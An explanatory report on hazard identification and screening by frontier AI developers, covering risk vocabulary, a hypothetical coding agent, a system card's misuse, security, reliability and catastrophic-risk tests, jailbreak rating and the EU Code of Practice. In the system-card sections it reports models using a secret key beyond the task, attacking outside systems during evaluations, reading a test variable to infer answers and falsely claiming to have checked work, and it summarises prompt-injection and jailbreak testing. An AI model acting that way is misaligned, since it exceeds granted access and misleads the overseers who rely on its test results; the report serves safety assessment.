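# How frontier AI developers identify and screen hazards

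## What it means to identify and screen hazards

Hazard identification means finding and describing what could cause harm, before anyone estimates how likely or severe the harm is. Screening is the next step, deciding which hazards get a full assessment and which are set aside. The nuclear power, aviation and medical device industries have long experience with both. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly do this work under safety frameworks, which are published documents describing how a developer assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

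Developers design tests and safeguards for the hazards they identify and keep after screening. They don't test for hazards they miss or screen out, so those hazards never show up as failed tests.

### An illustration: the coding agent

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer builds a coding agent: a language model that can write and run programs, open web pages and change files with little supervision. Staff test it inside the company for some weeks with web access switched on. Then the developer releases it, and customers let it work on their own machines. Among the things that could go wrong are these five:

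- It helps a user write malware.
- Somebody steals its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model.
- It deletes a user's files by mistake.
- It attacks an outside system during a test.
- It slowly makes users dependent on bad advice.

The malware case requires a user with bad intentions, but the files could be deleted during ordinary use by a customer. The attack on an outside system happens before the agent has any customers. Dependence would not look like an accident on any single day, and it may take a year to notice.

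### Hazard, event, consequence, risk

The standard risk management vocabulary is ISO 31073, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose text is identical to that of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). It defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", and a risk source as any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. Hazards are one kind of risk source. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) draw the distinction more sharply by defining a hazard as a property, condition or state that can cause harm once something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Other risk sources are not harmful in themselves. For example, if two managers each think the other signs off on a release, their confusion is a risk source but not a hazard.

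ISO defines an event as an occurrence or a change in a particular set of circumstances, and a consequence as the outcome of an event that affects somebody's objectives. In the deleted-files example, the hazard is the standing condition that the agent has permission to delete things and sometimes misreads what a user wants. The event is that the agent deletes a folder, and the consequence is a lost week of work. Strictly speaking, "it deletes a user's files by mistake" describes an event, but the five labels in the example name each hazard by the event it leads to because this is convenient.

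Two of the five fit the vocabulary less well. The theft of the weights is an event, but ISO notes that an event can also be a risk source. This one is, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards, recreating the malware hazard where the developer cannot watch for it. Dependence on bad advice does not happen at any one moment. ISO also counts "something that is expected which does not happen" as an event, so the closest thing to an event here is the user's failure to check an answer. The harm accumulates over many such omissions.

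Risk has two competing definitions. ISO's general vocabulary defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Product safety standards use a narrower definition, the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is the one that suits hazards. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that AI developers tend to leave their definition of risk implicit. Under either definition, a hazard becomes a risk only once someone has estimated its likelihood.

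Usage also varies between industries. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary, the "source of risk" is the nuclear fuel, and the hazard is whatever might set off an accident, such as an earthquake. Under ISO's definition, the fuel would be a hazard too.

### Where identification and screening sit in the process

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

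In planning, an organisation sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk. Some industries use numerical criteria. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which a framework requires more assessment or stronger safeguards. The choice of scope already excludes some hazards before anyone starts listing them, such as the attack during an internal test if the developer of the coding agent defines the scope as "the released product".

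In identification, which follows planning, people find, recognise and describe risks. They can draw on past incidents, theory, expert opinion and the needs of people the product affects. Engineers have structured techniques for this, such as the hazard and operability study. In analysis, assessors work out how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In evaluation, they compare the result with the criteria set during planning. AI developers use "evaluation" differently, to mean a test of a model, and Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2025 memo that such tests belong to analysis. Developers can test a model this way without anyone deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

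Mitigation means reducing the risk until it is acceptable. ISO uses the broader term "treatment" and warns that treatment can create new risks or change existing ones, so the process repeats. For example, if the developer adds a monitoring tool that reads every file the coding agent touches, the developer also has to consider what happens if an outsider gains access to that tool.

ISO's vocabulary has no entry for screening, which in practice falls between identification and analysis. Screening compares a hazard with criteria, as evaluation does, but it happens before the hazard has been analysed, so the assessor has only a description and a rough idea of it. Some screening is unavoidable because no organisation can fully assess every hazard that anyone can think of.

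Nuclear analysts, who face a related problem, can check whether they have screened out too much. Their models of a plant contain huge numbers of possible accident sequences, and they drop those whose calculated frequency falls below a cutoff, the truncation limit. Under guidance that the NRC cites, they should set the limit so low that lowering it further leaves the plant's total frequency of core damage stable. They can do this because they have already calculated each sequence's frequency. A developer screening hazards for a new model will seldom have such numbers. The thresholds in AI safety frameworks tend to be qualitative, as Ziosi and colleagues found, and often have no explicit link to likelihood or consequences.

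### What a risk register records

At the end of identification, organisations commonly record what they found in a risk register. At minimum, this is a list of risks. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Open Problems* that a register should also record the scope and assumptions of the identification, the methods used, and each change over time, so that an outsider can trace how the list was made.

An entry for the deleted files might describe the hazard, the event and the consequence, and add that a reviewer noticed the hazard while reading logs from the internal test. It might also note the assumption that the agent works only on a copy of the user's folder, and name a risk owner, ISO's term for the person or body with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. Suppose the team screens the hazard out because of that assumption, and six months later the product team lets the agent work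 on original files because customers found the copies annoying. Because the entry records the assumption, anyone who reads the register can see that the reason for setting the hazard aside no longer holds.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Much of the work of identifying AI hazards involves asking what about the model could cause them. Three kinds of risk source come up repeatedly. A capability is something the model is able to do, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in software. A propensity is something it tends to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of hallucination, which means producing false statements as if they were true. An affordance is something the model's setting lets it do through tools, network access or permissions, as when a coding agent has web access.

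Most of the five hazards need a mixture. An analyst who worked through the invented agent might write something like this:

| Hazard | Capability | Propensity | Affordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Writes working malicious code | Gives in when a user rewords a refused request | Open to any paying customer |
| Stolen weights | Makes the weights worth stealing | None needed | None needed; the weakness is in the developer's own security |
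| Deleted files | Runs commands on a file system | Guesses when an instruction is unclear | Permission to delete |
| Attack on an outside system | Finds and exploits weaknesses | Presses on with a task past its intended limits | Web access during the test |
| Dependence on bad advice | Gives advice good enough to earn trust | Sounds certain when wrong | Present in the user's work all day |

Hazards depend on what a model has access to as well as on its capabilities. If a developer turns off web access during an internal test, attacking an outside system becomes very hard, even though the model is the same. When the model is released, its capabilities may be the same as on the last day of testing, but it now has access to customers' files. A list of hazards based only on capabilities would not reflect this added access.

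This matters because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and propensities, such as undermining safeguards, but give less systematic attention to affordances and the setting in which people use the model. Some hazards also have their main source outside the model, as in the row for stolen weights, and studying the model's behaviour would not reveal them.

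### Two ways of organising the work

Under separate assessments, a developer uses a different team, method and set of tests to review each of misuse, security, reliability and catastrophic risk. Misuse reviewers consider customers with bad intentions, security staff consider intruders and disloyal employees, and reliability engineers study errors in ordinary work. The catastrophic-risk team usually starts from a short predefined set of severe risks, as the developers' frameworks do. For the coding agent, malware would go to the misuse team, the weights to security and the deleted files to reliability. Specialists are good at finding hazards in their field and can build tests that a generalist could not. Each team also does its initial screening by its own criteria and may never see what the others discarded.

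In a broad screen, one group reviews all types of hazard together before setting any aside. For the coding agent, the group would consider all five hazards and decide what to do with each. Specialists may still do the full assessments afterwards. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a roughly similar process for large-scale risks from general-purpose AI (GPAI), based on five types of risk, some of which overlap. Broad screening is difficult because one group must judge hazards as different as a stolen model and a user's growing laziness, probably with less expertise in either than a specialist would have.

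### Three ways to miss a hazard

A developer can miss a hazard because nobody lists it, because somebody lists it and then screens it out, or because the people running each assessment assume that another assessment covers it.

Hazards usually go unlisted because the available prompts did not suggest them. Incident databases are one such prompt, but as Ziosi and colleagues note, many depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent whatever drew public attention, and they cannot contain a type of accident that has not happened yet. Ready-made lists of AI risks also help, but they look more complete than they are. For the coding agent, dependence on bad advice is the hazard most likely to go unlisted, because it produces no incident to report. ISO acknowledges in a note that residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, "can contain unidentified risk". The NRC calls the resulting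 doubt completeness uncertainty and treats it separately from other uncertainties because analysts cannot quantify it.

Screening out a listed hazard is often correct. A team that assesses catastrophic risk may set a severity floor, which is the minimum scale of harm a hazard must be able to cause. A deleted folder that loses someone a week of work falls far below that floor, so the team should not spend time on it. Screening out a hazard becomes a miss if the hazard deserved a full assessment somewhere and got none, or if the reasons for dropping it later stopped being true. Screening out also differs from what ISO calls risk acceptance, which is an informed decision to take a particular risk and keep it under monitoring and review. A team that drops a hazard on a rough first impression has not made an informed decision, and unless the team keeps a record, nobody is likely to review it.

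The remaining failure, in which each team relies on another, can happen without anyone being ignorant or careless. In the attack on an outside system during a test, four teams each have a defensible reason not to take on the hazard, so no one is responsible for it. The misuse team sees no malicious user. Security staff protect only the company's own systems. The reliability engineers plan to study the agent after release, as customers will use it. The catastrophic-risk team judges that one breached server is below its threshold for severity.

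Better categories help only to a point, because any set of them will leave some hazards hard to place. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malware fits under malicious use and the deleted files under malfunctions. The attack on an outside system is probably a malfunction too, under loss of control. Dependence comes closest to the systemic risks, which include risks to human autonomy. Theft of the weights has no heading of its own in the chapter on risks. Even mature industries have had this problem. The NRC reports that the term "internal event" had no consistent definition until a 2009 revision of the US standard for nuclear risk analysis, and that some analysts included fires inside the plant while others did not.

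From the outside, it can be hard to tell a hazard that each team left to another from one that nobody thought of, because both may be missing from every register, but they need different remedies. The four teams needed to compare their exclusions rather than imagine more hazards, since each may already have known that an agent with web access could attack something. A register can reveal this kind of gap only if each team records what it left out and who it expected to deal with it.

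## Separate assessments for misuse, security, reliability and catastrophic risk

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, along with a system card, the safety report that developers now issue with a new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows what separate assessments look like in practice. Its chapters have titles such as "Robustness", "Hallucinations", "Alignment" and "Preparedness" rather than misuse, security, reliability and catastrophic risk, but most of the tests in them belong fairly clearly to one of those four assessments, and a few could go under two.

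OpenAI mostly does not say which team ran which test. The best clue is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's and the EU's rules on frontier AI. The people who can propose changes to it include the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer, whose titles roughly match misuse, catastrophic risk and security. No title on the list matches reliability.

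### Misuse

The misuse assessment starts from OpenAI's written policies on what its models must not help with, and from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. The subjects include hate, self-harm, fraud and planning violence. Testers give the new model these conversations and measure how often its answers and actions stay within policy. They switch off outer safeguards, such as filters that block harmful replies, to see how the model behaves by itself. They also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

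OpenAI then tests Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Automated attackers wrote the prompts. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style. On the prompts about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of the time, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the gap is partly due to the attackers having written the prompts to beat older models.

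These results inform decisions about refusals, filters and accounts. For Astra, OpenAI trained a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers high risk. After launch, it can also suspend or ban an account if the user keeps trying to do something harmful.

### Security

Security staff have two different jobs. One is to protect the weights, customer data and training systems from outsiders and disloyal employees. OpenAI's programmes for threat intelligence, insider risk, and detection and response supply information about who might attack and how. Staff check the company's defences through penetration tests, red teaming (attacks by friendly experts) and outside audits. The system card describes this work in two paragraphs and includes no test results. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and withholds details that could help attackers, so outsiders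 can't verify much of this work.

The other job is to protect users from attacks that arrive through the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping an agent will obey them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, averaged over queries. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, tried 1,810 and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable because they used different sets of attacks. But real attackers can usually try more than once, so Gray Swan's figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent read their email.

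Security findings help OpenAI decide how tightly to isolate a model and who inside the company can use it. In one new test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software chosen to resemble parts of OpenAI's internal systems, and Sol broke into one. Such software is only the first layer of defence, and virtual machines and other barriers surround it. OpenAI uses the results to see where strengthening that layer would improve security. When OpenAI tightened its internal rules for Astra, it also paused any work that did not yet comply.

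### Reliability

Reliability tests check for errors in ordinary work, where nobody is attacking the model or asking for anything harmful. To test for hallucinations, OpenAI uses conversations in which users complained of factual errors. It checks whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. For medical work, OpenAI uses HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks for clinicians. Astra scored 64.7 and Sol 60.5, adjusted for answer length.

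To test agents, OpenAI built simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. Astra, the newer model, caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the older Sol. Adding a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval cut Sol's rate by more than half, to 8.0%, but Astra's only to 3.0%.

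OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. For each task it kept the earlier conversation, had each model produce a new final step, and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed that it was aware it might be in a test, which could have made it behave better than it would in real use. But when OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness, the gap between the models stayed about the same.

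OpenAI puts the workplace tests and the replayed tasks under "Alignment", its term for whether a model acts as people intend. Much of what OpenAI finds this way would count as unreliability in other industries. OpenAI uses the results when deciding on training, confirmation rules and monitoring. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. But OpenAI mostly reports reliability by comparing a model with the previous one. For example, it reports that Astra makes fewer factual errors than Sol without saying how many errors would have been too many.

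### Catastrophic risk

OpenAI sets the thresholds for its catastrophic-risk assessment in advance. Under its Preparedness Framework, it tests for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Individual tests also have "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached one of those levels.

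For biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it tests models on that. One test has 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the level of the best fifth of expert virologists. The experts averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra passed the threshold on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution.

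One of those three passes depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. Astra refused many questions in a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because the model may be able to answer questions it refuses, and this raised the score to 90%. Without the adjustment, Astra would have passed two of the four tests.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI retired its older tests because models had come close to the maximum score. Its experts instead asked Astra to break into real, well-protected software and gave it no advice. Astra produced a working attack on a web browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86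 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, so the two findings are in some tension. OpenAI took the more cautious reading and concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

OpenAI uses this assessment in deciding whether to release the model and to whom. Its Safety Advisory Group receives an internal report on safeguards and makes a recommendation, and company leaders then decide. OpenAI announced before the launch that only a group of testers would initially be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

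### Threat modelling, step by step

Developers use threat modelling to work out how a model could contribute to a disaster, and therefore whether risks such as laboratory skill or browser attacks are worth testing. They describe paths from an actor or a model behaviour to a specific harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two starting points in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can begin with a catastrophe and work backward to how AI might enable it, or begin with something a model can do and work forward to how it might cause harm. The Forum recommends doing both.

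The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives more detail for cyberattacks. Suppose analysts are worried about an attack that shuts down a water utility. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra similarly include the disruption of industrial control systems.

The analysts work backward from the pumps stopping. To stop them, the attacker has to control the equipment. That requires crossing from the utility's office network into the network that runs the pumps, after first entering the office network through some weakness. Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain. To construct one, the analysts can use public catalogues of real attackers' methods, such as MITRE ATT&CK, and study past disasters, such as the NotPetya attack.

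Working forward, analysts might start with a new model that is good at finding zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and ask where in the attack chain this would help. It would help with the first break-in, and perhaps also with crossing between networks, which the analysts may have assumed only an insider could do.

Next, the analysts specify the actor. A small criminal group may be unable to find a zero-day, so a model that finds one removes that obstacle. A state intelligence service can already find zero-days and might gain only speed. The Forum calls such obstacles bottlenecks, and much of a threat model's value comes from identifying them correctly. The analysts also write down their assumptions, such as which tools the attacker has and which weaknesses are in scope.

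The analysts then design tests for these bottlenecks. The Forum lists five tasks worth checking: planning an attack, finding a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. For each, testers should ask whether the model does significantly better than other available resources, since a model that only repeats what a search engine finds has not removed a bottleneck. But if the analysts decide that the hardest part of the water attack is understanding the pumps, a test on web browsers gives them little evidence about it, and they would need a different test or an expert's opinion.

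Finally, they update the threat model as attackers change their methods and new test results arrive. Even with a well-kept threat model, they still have to rely heavily on judgement. The Forum says it is still unclear which combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also says its members' frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally lack thresholds for highly skilled ones, who may be able to do the most harm. OpenAI says it assessed threats from both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations for Astra.

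The choice of bottleneck can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In version 3.3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic changed its threat model for novel chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the old wording covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new wording covers only those that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" at the level of world-leading specialists. He objects that this treats elite expertise as the only bottleneck, which makes the threshold harder to reach. That seems right, based on his description of the change. A model that greatly sped up laboratory work but could not replace a leading virologist would no longer count.

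### How the developers divide the field

The Forum found in 2025 that each member's framework covered at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Beyond that, developers divide hazards into categories differently.

| Framework | Severe-risk domains |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP evaluations (May 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research and development; high-stakes misalignment |
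| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment |
| Meta (2025 version) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI (2025 version) | Malicious use; loss of control |

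Developers often change these boundaries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five developers had published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the US and EU approached. The 2025 entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may therefore be out of date.

OpenAI appears twice because it has two frameworks. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements and uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which can go further than the law. Self-improvement is a separate category in the Preparedness Framework but comes under loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework. Only the Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation; OpenAI had earlier dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not set out risk tiers for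 it, though it has for the other three categories. It thinks monitoring after release suits much of the manipulation risk better than testing before release.

Anthropic's list, which comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, omits cybersecurity, but Anthropic does restrict it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms and says that the form for general use has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A reader who looked only at the RSP evaluations would therefore get the wrong idea of what Anthropic guards against.

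Developers can also mean different things by the same heading. In the thresholds the Forum collected in January 2026, Meta's cyber domain includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover finding software flaws and attacking systems, and OpenAI handles requests to commit fraud mainly through its ordinary misuse policies. The same scam could therefore fall under catastrophic-risk assessment at Meta and misuse assessment at OpenAI.

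Meta and Google DeepMind also phrase their thresholds differently. Meta asks about outcomes, such as whether a model could break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. Meta's version is easier to test, because a tester can build such a network and see whether the model gets in. Google DeepMind's is closer to what people care about, but someone has to estimate the harm.

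No row has a heading for reliability or stolen weights. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a chapter on protecting weights, but it describes security controls and does not treat theft as a risk category with its own tiers.

### The case for keeping the assessments apart

The Forum argues that frameworks for severe risks should be narrow. Many developers already have broader policies for ordinary risks, and the frameworks add scrutiny for a few risks that ordinary methods may not handle. This scrutiny is demanding because developers have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet, and they may have to limit a release or stop development. The Forum therefore reserves it for risks that go beyond what existing tools can handle and are severe, credible, and fast or irreversible. Nuclear energy, finance and national security also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional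 precautions.

The Forum adds that governments in different countries generally recognise these risks, and that international law already covers some of them. People disagree much more about other AI harms, partly for cultural reasons. A company that sells the same model in many countries can therefore defend a threshold for biological weapons almost anywhere, but would find it harder to defend one for offensive jokes, for example.

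The best argument for separation, though, may be that someone with only a general knowledge of AI risk could easily miss problems with a test score. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff suspected the score was too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different published flaw, and used that instead. In a biology test, staff found that some earlier versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test's software to work out how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI has retired that test.

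Specialist teams can also handle information that a wider group should not have. OpenAI does not publish its detailed biological scenarios because they could help an attacker, but it has shared them with selected outside experts. It also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A committee that reviewed every kind of hazard together would have to do without this information or let more people see it.

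Thresholds and owners make it harder to put off a decision. The Forum describes an "if-then" structure, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level. Once OpenAI determined that Astra might reach Critical, it strengthened its safeguards for work inside the company as well as for customers. OpenAI still uses judgment in applying the thresholds. It weighs all the evidence and sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule this out. But with thresholds and owners in place, it was clear which group had to make a recommendation and which safeguards had to be ready, as it would not have been if OpenAI had only a vague worry about cyberattacks.

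Thorough assessments also take a lot of computing and expert time. OpenAI estimates that part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, not counting the attacking models. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to prepare for future biological risks, and it recruited 12 scientists with doctorates to set the benchmark for a single laboratory test. No developer could do all of this for every way a model might annoy or mislead someone, so it is reasonable to prioritize irreversible harm when effort is limited.

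Separate thresholds also let developers reuse earlier work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses alignment risk partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5. The company had already judged Fable 5, which is more capable, to pose very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This reasoning is sensible as long as the risk comes mainly from the model, but it is less reassuring if customers give Opus 5 more permissions than Fable 5.

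The Forum's argument depends on the broader policies working. A narrow framework is a good use of scarce effort if someone else deals competently with the hazards it leaves out. Otherwise, the developer assesses a few hazards carefully and does little to assess the rest.

### Rating a jailbreak

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework is more detailed than ordinary misuse testing, which checks whether a model gave a harmful answer. It rates how much a particular jailbreak would help someone carry out a cyberattack and how likely attackers are to find and use it. The framework resembles CVSS, a standard system for rating security flaws, and gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four dimensions, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

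| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
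| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain matters most because it sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. For example, suppose a jailbreak gets a model to crash a website by flooding it with traffic. Criminals can already buy this service cheaply, so the capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak gets a low rating even if it is widely known. The Forum says that a jailbreak with zero capability gain can still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

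OpenAI's outside testers used a similar approach for Astra. They first checked whether a jailbreak produced behaviour that OpenAI's policies should block, and then whether the model could still do the task well. A jailbreak is not much use to an attacker if the model complies but writes broken code. For cybersecurity, they measured the model's performance on a small part of ExploitBench before moving to the full test. The four testing companies found no jailbreak that met both criteria.

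Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity framework, which Tom's Hardware describes as strikingly similar to the Forum's. Both measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time. This keeps engineers focused on jailbreaks that change what attackers can do. But if another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak's rating can fall because it adds less to what attackers already have, even though its victims are no safer. In its 2025 report, the Forum warned of a similar problem with safety thresholds, which it called "risk creep", where many models can each add a little risk until the total is large.

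The framework is still a draft. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until December 21 and advises people not to rely on it before then. It covers only cyberattacks, so biology would need its own rating system.

### What this design catches in the coding agent

Malware gets the most attention of the five hazards in the coding-agent example. The misuse team would test whether the agent refuses to write it and whether jailbreaks can make the agent comply. If the agent could also find zero-day vulnerabilities, the catastrophic-risk team would test whether its capabilities reach the cyber threshold. If one team underestimated the problem, the other would have a fair chance of noticing.

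The security assessment covers theft of model weights, and the catastrophic-risk assessment helps determine how much protection the weights need. OpenAI added encryption and tighter access controls for Astra because of its cyber capabilities. A model that could do little harm if stolen would not justify the same expense.

The reliability team would catch the deleted files. OpenAI counts destructive actions separately in its simulated workplaces. Without the confirmation policy, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra took none. How accurate these results are depends on how closely the simulation matches customers' use, including whether the agent works on copies or originals.

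The attack on an outside system would now have a good chance of being caught, because developers recently extended one of their assessments to cover such attacks. OpenAI added a test for this behaviour after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gives Astra a very hard hacking problem with a forbidden shortcut available, and Astra never attacked the shortcut. Astra did worse in a different simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, where internet access appeared to be on by accident. It went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. A company that saw cyber risk only as criminals misusing its product would have no reason to run either test. OpenAI's cyber threat model for Astra also covers attacks that the model starts by itself,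 including during internal development.

Separate assessments mostly miss dependence on bad advice. Hallucination tests can show that the agent gives wrong answers, and OpenAI's deception tests can show that it claims to have checked work when it hasn't. OpenAI also simulates long conversations to look for emotional reliance, but a programmer can stop reading the agent's code before running it without being emotionally attached to the agent. To find this hazard, someone would have to follow the same users for months and see whether they still check the agent's work. Astra's system card reports no such study.

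## One broad screen across all hazard types

A broad screen would at least list dependence on bad advice as a possible hazard. The most detailed broad screen in use is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way. The underlying rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement was due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

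Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In an accompanying statement, they say they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter covers what the EU AI Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It therefore covers many kinds of harm, but only large-scale ones.

### From five types of risk to scenarios

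The developer starts by listing risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can draw on a supplied list of examples. Some are familiar, such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. Others, such as public mental health, non-human welfare and the concentration of power, have no separate domain in any of the company frameworks compared earlier.

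The five types describe who or what could be harmed, regardless of how the harm comes about. If a hospital loses its patient records, that is a risk to public health whether a criminal used the model to attack the hospital or an agent deleted the records by mistake. If misuse and reliability were assessed separately, someone would first have to decide which assessment the case belonged to.

The developer must compile this list from its own tests and from outside information, such as incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews, or surveys of the people a model affects. It must also consider serious incidents, near misses (situations that could have become serious incidents), and relevant warnings from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules.

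Next, the developer analyses the nature of each risk on the list. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the model. Six other characteristics also count towards treating a risk as systemic:

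- It grows as models become more capable.
- It grows as more people use the model.
- It can happen faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The developer also examines where each risk comes from. An appendix gives non-exhaustive lists of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources. The propensities include power-seeking, but also hallucination and unreliable performance, which OpenAI tests for separately from catastrophic risk. The affordances include access to tools, the number of users, the level of human oversight and how easily someone could steal the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says these lists suit AI agents well, and gives learning new tasks and colluding with other AI systems as examples.

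The developer then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. The Code has little detail on this screening step and no formula for weighing the six contributing characteristics against each other, so two developers could start with the same list and reasonably drop different risks. The essential characteristics probably exclude the most risks. If an older, weaker model could cause a harm just as well, it would be hard to call that harm specific to high-impact capabilities, however many people it affects.

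Four risks go through regardless of this analysis:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).** The model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or much more damaging, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
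- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

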